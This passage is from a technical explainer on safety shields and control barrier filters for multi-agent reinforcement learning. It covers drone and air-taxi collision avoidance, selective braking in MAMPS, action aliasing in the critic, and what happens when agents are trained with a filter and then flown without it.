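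where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, and $p_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are its relative position and velocity. The second factor is positive only if the two agents are approaching each other. A single neighbour costs nothing, because the filter can handle one.

The filter applies only one constraint per agent, for the neighbour with the lowest cooperative value. This avoids contradictory constraints but ignores every other neighbour. The 2016 paper on three vehicles tested a similar rule as a baseline and found that the vehicles alternated in avoiding each other. The paper attributes this to the lack of a common order of priority.

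For the first half of training, the agents learn with no filter and no conflict penalty. Choi and colleagues then switch on the filter and gradually raise the required separation from zero to its full value, scaling the conflict range with it. This prevents the agents from becoming too cautious before they have learned the task. Because the agents are unprotected during the first half, that stage has to take place in simulation.

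Only the pairwise filter has a safety proof, and that proof assumes that both agents solve the same problem. If agent 1's most urgent neighbour is agent 2, but agent 2's is agent 3, then agents 1 and 2 solve different problems and the proof no longer covers them. The system relies on the learned policy to make such situations rare, without a guarantee that it will.

### Tests with drones and air taxis

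Choi and colleagues first compared nine ways of training simulated drones, and every drone flew with the filter during testing. No drone violated the required separation unless it had started too close to another, but the training method affected how well the drones did their task. With six drones and three waypoints each, drones trained without any safety measures reached 2.11 waypoints on average, while those trained with the full method reached 2.42. The full method also reduced the share of time steps with several drones in conflict range from 21.9% to 15.1%. Penalising drones whenever the filter intervened reduced this share to 6.9%, but these drones reached only 1.74 waypoints.

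In another test, drones trained in groups of four flew in a group of eight. The layered system had no near-collisions in 25 episodes. With a filter based on a hand-designed barrier function, drones were too close in 8.8% of the recorded data. In a flight with three real drones, the layered system finished the course in 12.95 seconds. When the policy was trained without the filter but flown with it, the flight took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and the drone had to come back.

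The air-taxi simulations used estimates of peak traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area and a required separation of 1,500 feet. Either eight aircraft merged into one corridor, or 16 flew through two crossing corridors. In this table, a near-collision means that aircraft came closer than the required separation, and a conflict means that several aircraft were in conflict range.

| Traffic | Training | Travel time | Near-collisions | Conflicts |
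|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | no safety measures | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| | filter, no conflict penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| | full method | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | no safety measures | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| | filter, no conflict penalty | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| | full method | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The clearest gain was in travel time, which fell by a third in both scenarios compared with training without safety measures. The evidence on safety is weaker, because near-collisions more than halved in merging traffic but hardly changed in crossing traffic. The fall in merging traffic wasn't due to fewer conflicts, which were more common there with the full method than without safety measures.

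Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for encounters between more than two agents. Their system also works only in two dimensions. The real drones got their positions from a motion-capture system instead of their own sensors. The researchers did not test real fixed-wing aircraft or study the effect of a limited communication range.

### Switching only some agents to the fallback

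Multi-agent model predictive shielding avoids leaky corners by simulating the whole group together. Like the version for one robot, it allows a step only if the fallback policy can still bring every agent safely to rest afterwards. The simplest approach would treat the team as one large robot, but then every agent has to brake whenever one is in danger. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, switch only the agents that need it:

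1. Simulate one step in which every agent follows its task policy, then simulate the fallback policy for all of them.
2. If every agent comes to rest safely, carry out the step.
3. Otherwise, switch the agents that failed the check to the fallback policy and simulate again.
4. If a round fails but adds no new agents to the fallback, switch all of them.

In the paper's example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right will run into it, so that robot has to brake too, while the one on the left can carry on. With ten agents, testing every combination of which agents brake could take 1,024 simulations, but adding braking agents step by step, as in this example, needs at most 11. Because this procedure doesn't test every combination, it may brake more agents than necessary.

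Zhang, Bastani and Kumar prove that a team which starts safely at rest never has a collision, whatever the task policies do. The guarantee covers the whole group because the shield checks one joint plan. If all three robots in the corridor run this shield, brake at 4 m/s² and decide every half-second, the outer two can keep driving until they are 1 metre from the middle robot, and they stop half a metre away from it. The shield requires known, deterministic dynamics and a central computer with access to every agent's state and policy. It can't make the outer robots brake if they belong to someone else.

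In 500 simulated episodes per setting, the shield prevented every collision. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept agents safe less than half the time. In many settings, agents reached their goals about ten times as often with the selective shield as with the shield that braked everyone. The selective shield's success rate was close to the unshielded rate with three agents but well below it with four, probably because the agents had to brake for each other more often.

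More recent methods divide the space between agents instead of using a central check. In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each agent has its own safe set and keeps it if a new one would overlap another agent's. The paper proves that if the sets start separate, they stay separate. In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026), agents work out their neighbours' sets from the states they sense, so they don't need to exchange planned trajectories.

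### One barrier function for a whole neighbourhood

A graph control barrier function assigns one value to an agent and all its neighbours together. It can therefore be negative for the robot in the corridor, even though each neighbour alone would be harmless. In *GCBF+*, every agent uses the same function $h$, which must satisfy

$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\,\dot{x}_j + \gamma\, h(x_{\mathcal{N}_i}) \ge 0$$

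for each agent $i$. The set $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the agent and its neighbours, and $\dot x_j$ is the motion of each one under the policy they share. A neighbour's influence must fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so that $h$ doesn't jump when someone enters or leaves. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a function which meets these conditions everywhere keeps a team of any size safe, provided that the team starts in the function's safe set and every agent acts accordingly.

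One neural network learns the function and another learns the policy. The training program labels a state as safe only if the agent stays safe under the current policy for a set number of steps, usually 32. The first network can therefore learn to recognize a dangerous state before a collision happens. Shortening the test to four steps made the learned policy less safe.

They trained the networks with eight agents and tested them with up to 1,024. In two environments with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. In more crowded tests without obstacles, more than 80% of the agents avoided collisions, but in a team of that size many could still collide. Fewer agents reached their goals as crowding increased, probably because the policy can't resolve deadlocks. Six real drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

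DG-PPO, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, learns a graph barrier function without a model of the dynamics. When Choi and colleagues tested it with eight drones, all of them reached their goals, but they were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded data. Like the layered system, DG-PPO had trained with only four drones.

The theorem in *GCBF+* applies to a function that meets the conditions in every state, but training penalises violations only in the states it samples. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying their networks is difficult and may be impossible. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (November 2026) still described the learned functions in this line of work as unverified, so the evidence that they protect larger teams comes from experiments.

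## How does a shield change what the agent learns?

A shield usually lets an agent learn its task in fewer trials, but the agent learns to act together with the shield and may never learn to be safe without it. This does little harm if the shield stays the same and remains in place after training, and in theory the agent can still find the best safe policy in that case. If the designer removes the shield, the agent can start making the mistakes that the shield used to correct.

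### Fewer wasted trials and fewer options

A shield speeds up learning most when pursuing reward leads the agent towards danger. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (October 2025), Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks. In the first, the car earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. With a filter that checked whether it could still stop in time, the car learned substantially faster and earned more reward than an unfiltered car, and never hit the wall. In the second, the car drove to a fixed goal among pillars. The filter again prevented every collision but hardly changed the speed of learning, probably because the direct route was often safe.

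A shield can also simplify the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent does not need to learn what the shield already enforces, so the designer can leave it out of the reward. But the article also warns that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield can block the exploration needed to find the best policy. In the article's delivery drone example, the shield forbade the shorter route at a risk threshold of zero, so more training could not have recovered the lost reward.

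One way to avoid interfering with learning is to train without a filter and add one afterwards, but the policy then has no experience of being corrected. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a small drone given a filter only after training followed its set path poorly. Such controllers can also chatter, as the corridor robot did when it switched back and forth between driving and braking.

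Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then filtered the agent's actions in training, penalized it for the size of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. With these changes, the drone learned from fewer samples, flew more smoothly, and broke no constraints during training. They caution that an agent trained this way may come to depend on its filter.

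### A fixed shield creates a new environment

Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. From the agent's side, the filter is part of the environment, which now has the transition function and reward

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \varphi(s,a)), \qquad r_\varphi(s,a) = r(s,\varphi(s,a)).$$

This is an ordinary MDP as long as $\varphi$ doesn't change. An algorithm that converges on every such MDP therefore also converges behind the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is also as good as the best policy that never fails, under these conditions:

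1. The filter is perfect. It changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set, and its replacement always keeps the agent inside.
2. The filter, the transition probabilities and the reward function stay the same over time.
3. Rewards are bounded.
4. Every training episode starts in the safe set.
5. The agent uses the same filter after training.

The proof shows that the best policy behind a perfect filter earns the same reward as the best safe policy without one. It can't earn less, because a perfect filter never changes a safe action, so the best safe policy earns the same reward behind it. It can't earn more, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

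With a filter that is safe but too cautious, the agent can still converge, but only to the best policy the filter permits. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for an algorithm that otherwise lacks that guarantee, or bound how long learning takes. The car experiments used neural network filters, and the one that relied only on a learned safety value allowed some violations.

### When the shield or the other agents keep changing

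In the corridor example, suppose the robot proposes to hold its speed at a gap of 6 metres. The worst-case filter makes it brake, while the filter with a forecast region of 0.8 metres lets it continue. If the designer replaces one filter with the other during training, the same proposal has a different result, and the values the robot has learned are out of date. Recalibrating a forecast or updating an adaptive shield can have the same effect. Convergence guarantees apply again only once the shield stops changing.

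*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the task policy at the same time, but on different data. The task policy learns only from runs of its current version, so old experience with an earlier filter does not distort its training. The filter also learns from older data, including unsafe and nearly unsafe moments, so it continues to recognize dangers that the current policy no longer encounters. This division is sensible, but the theorem by Oh and colleagues does not cover a filter that is still learning.

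The premise fails when other agents are also learning, even if the shield is fixed, because the next state depends on their policies too. *Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to a game between two players who both use perfect filters. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The paper proves that a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players are restricted to safe policies, but it does not prove that two learning players will reach one.

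### Many proposals, one executed action

A filter that projects each unsafe action to the nearest safe one can turn many different proposed actions into the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It can mislead the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action.

Suppose the gap in the corridor is 5 metres, so the robot has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. Braking at 3 m/s² is slightly better because it leaves less braking for later. Say the expected return is 12 for braking at 3 m/s² and 10 for braking at 2.5 m/s². The last column subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the correction.

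| Proposal | Executed action | Learned value | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake at 3 m/s² | brake at 3 m/s² | 12 | 12 |
| brake at 2.5 m/s² | brake at 2.5 m/s² | 10 | 10 |
| hold speed | brake at 2.5 m/s² | 10 | 3.75 |
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | brake at 2.5 m/s² | 10 | −10.25 |

Without the penalty, a robot that proposes to hold its speed would get the same 10 for proposing slightly more or less acceleration, so the learner gets no signal that braking at 3 m/s² would earn 12. The value of 10 is also correct only while the filter is on. With the filter off, holding speed could end in a collision, so the learner has greatly overrated that action.

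A shield can sometimes stop learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failed run in which the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. A correction penalty restored the missing signal.

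Like *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action. This removes the false value for holding speed but leaves the critic with no data on unsafe actions. It also doesn't suit on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own choices. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that these methods have to store the proposed action instead.

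### Penalties and other remedies

Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the filter as part of the environment, as above, with making it the last layer of the policy network. In the second case, the critic evaluates only safe actions, and the learner calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. When a robot proposes to hold its speed, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so the learner again gets no signal.

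The best achievable return is provably the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. In practice, aliasing does more damage when the filter is in the policy. In the environment version, the critic's errors often leave a slight slope where the true values are flat, which can be enough to move the policy. In the policy version, the slope there is exactly zero. In tests with a deterministic learning algorithm, the environment version clearly did better on three of four tasks, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. For one common class of algorithms with random policies, the two versions make identical updates.

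They then tested three remedies:

- **A correction penalty in the reward.** This is the remedy in the table, and it applies when the filter is in the environment. The critic also learns about later corrections, so the policy can move well inside the safe region. Too large a penalty seriously harmed performance on a pendulum task.
- **A loss on each correction.** When the filter is in the policy, the learner can directly reduce the distance between the proposal and the executed action. This ignores future corrections and only brings the policy to the edge of the safe region. In the example, it would lead the robot to brake at 2.5 m/s² but not at 3.
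- **A penalty critic.** A second critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduced, estimates the total of future correction penalties for each proposal. It gives the policy version the same long-term information as a penalty in the reward.

Both remedies for the policy version improved its results on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on two balancing tasks and on controlling a building's energy use, where safe actions also tend to earn high reward. The simple loss did better on a navigation task, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe region. On every task, at least one improved policy version matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Because of this extra training time, putting the filter in the environment is a reasonable default.

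### Choosing the replacement action

When several safe actions are available, the nearest one or a fixed fallback may be a poor choice for the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) show this on small grids in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. The Dyna-Q algorithm learns a model of its environment and practises in it between real steps. They trained an agent on one grid, then put new obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it permanently stuck in front of the obstacle.

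One shield checks whether the agent's plan stays safe for the next few steps. If it doesn't, the shield makes a temporary copy of the agent's action values for nearby cells and updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield switched on. The agent then takes the action the copy rates best. With a prediction horizon of zero, the agent went back and forth in a loop. With a horizon of one, it found another route and needed on average 6% more steps than the shortest path. A horizon of two reduced this to 5% but took about 50% more computing time per step.

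In a second test, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The "stop" shield did slightly better because waiting happened to be the best choice. If the gate had stayed closed for seven steps or more, going around would have been quicker.

Jin and colleagues argue that their method finds the best safe route if the obstacles don't move, the model is complete and the horizon covers every cell the agent can reach. An obstacle that can move one cell per step in any of four directions could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in their grids. Another agent can therefore leave few good replacement actions.

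### Training with a filter and flying without it

A central filter for a team depends on fast communication, which is a strong reason to want a policy that works without it. In November 2026, Gadipudi and colleagues measured the effect of removing the filter after training. Three simulated agents had to cross an arena with four obstacles, and each could sense only what was within 3 metres. They trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, while a filter prevented every collision. Without the filter, all of them still reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision, because the agents had learned the task but relied on the filter to avoid collisions.

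Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. Action aliasing made unsafe proposals look good, and the filter kept the agents away from near-collisions, so the data contained no examples of how to escape one.

To deal with aliasing, they use implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that the agents carried out, so the learner never has to estimate the value of a proposal that the filter rejected. The policy then imitates the executed actions, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the usual outcome in that state. With $\beta = 3$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero.

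To fill the gap in the data, a program generates near-collisions. It places agents within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another agent, and has them move towards it. The filter computes a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to copy that action, a process called distillation. This data can be produced without putting any agent in danger, and no training run had a collision.

With local sensing, the final policies had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes, 300 in each of six settings. At 95% confidence, the collision rate in any one setting is therefore below about 1%. A rival method that added safety terms to the reward collided in up to 44% of episodes. In the hardest scenes, policies that could observe the whole arena did worse than those with local sensing, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, where the local policies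 waited. About 5% of the local agents did not reach their goals because they waited.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and tested the policies on a larger team than in training. The figures are the share of episodes with a collision.

| Training | 3 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| copying the filter only | 0.0% | 2.0% |
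| soft actor-critic and copying | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| executed actions and copying | 0.0% | 7.0% |

Most of the safety therefore comes from copying the filter at invented near-collisions. In the larger team, learning from reward raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 92.6% to 99.6%, but it led to more collisions than copying alone. Doubling the weight on copying reduced collisions among 16 agents to 1.3%, and just as many agents reached their goals.

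In separate tests with up to 20 agents, policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. When starts and goals were random, the collision rate stayed below 1% up to 16 agents and reached 3.3% at 20. When all agents had to cross at the centre, collisions appeared in teams of more than 12. The policy took 0.6 milliseconds per agent regardless of team size. The central filter took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents, but for 20 agents it took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions.

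Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the policies without a filter on teams of three and five small drones, using a motion-capture system to supply the positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening, and the policy steered them into each other. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

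### The coverage assumption

The researchers also prove a safety guarantee for a policy that copies the filter imperfectly. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin $\rho$, so a collision requires $h < -\rho$. The filter lets $h$ shrink no faster than $\alpha h$. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this rate by more than $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. With their values of $\alpha = 3$ per second and $\rho = 7.5$ centimetres, errors of less than 0.225 m/s cannot cause a collision, however long the agent runs.

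Nobody can check that the error stays this small in every state, so they also limit the probability of a collision at any one step:

$$P(\text{collision}) \le \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

The squared error $\nu^2$ is averaged over the states used for copying. The constant $C$ expresses the coverage assumption, which is that the deployed team enters no region of states more than $C$ times as often as the training program samples it. If the team often reaches situations that the program never generates, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

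Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. If the typical error is 0.05 m/s and $C = 1$, the bound allows a 5% chance of a collision with a given obstacle at each step. A step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the bounds add up to about 99% after one second. The measured collision rates are far lower and are better evidence of safety.

Gadipudi and colleagues estimated in simulation that $C$ was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but up to 8 for pairs of agents. A designer can measure $C$ only by running the team without the filter, and a stranger who behaves differently from the team would change its value. The probability bound also applies only to agents that can change velocity instantly. For agents with limited acceleration, such as drones, the researchers rely on tests.

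### Training the filter first

*Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, by contrast, never removes the filter. It first trains the filter against a simulated opponent that tries to cause failures, then trains the task policy with the filter fixed and no safety terms in the reward. The policy can learn to work with the filter, and aliasing does less harm because the unsafe proposals never take effect.

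In a test of this, two four-legged robots each tried to cross the other's line first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with the filter avoided violations in 90.0% of games and won 76.5%, while the best of four methods that trained without one won 56.0%.

Adding the same filter to the other four methods after training raised their safe rates by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, the added filter lowered the win rates of three of the four by about 10 to 22 points. Those policies were trained without a filter and often proposed actions that it had to correct.

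Against a human opponent, the robot trained inside the filter scored in 7 of 10 attacks and defended successfully in 7 of 10 defences. It committed a violation in 3 of the 20 trials. The theorem assumes perfect filters and an opponent who also plays safely, but neither assumption held in these trials.

### Should a shield ever be removed?

If the shield can run in time and gets the information it needs, removing it brings little benefit. The theorem by Oh and colleagues holds only if the same filter stays in place after training. No method described here guarantees that a learned policy will be safe without a shield. Even in the small grid worlds of Carr and colleagues, gradually withdrawing the shield led to a few violations.

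Training a policy to be safe without the shield is still worthwhile, because it can protect the agent if the shield fails. A correction penalty or distillation also makes interventions rarer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will propose only safe actions, which is a reason to keep the shield as well.

The case for removing the filter is strongest when a team of agents can't support a central one. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter used only a third of the available time even with 20 agents, so computing time alone did not force them to remove it. Collecting every agent's state and proposed action over a radio link is harder. For agents that can change velocity instantly, the researchers prove that no two will collide if each keeps its own share of the constraint error below a fixed limit. An agent can calculate its share from what it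 senses. They plan to monitor this error during operation to find where the policy needs more training. A designer could also use the error to trigger a local filter as a fallback in place of the central one.
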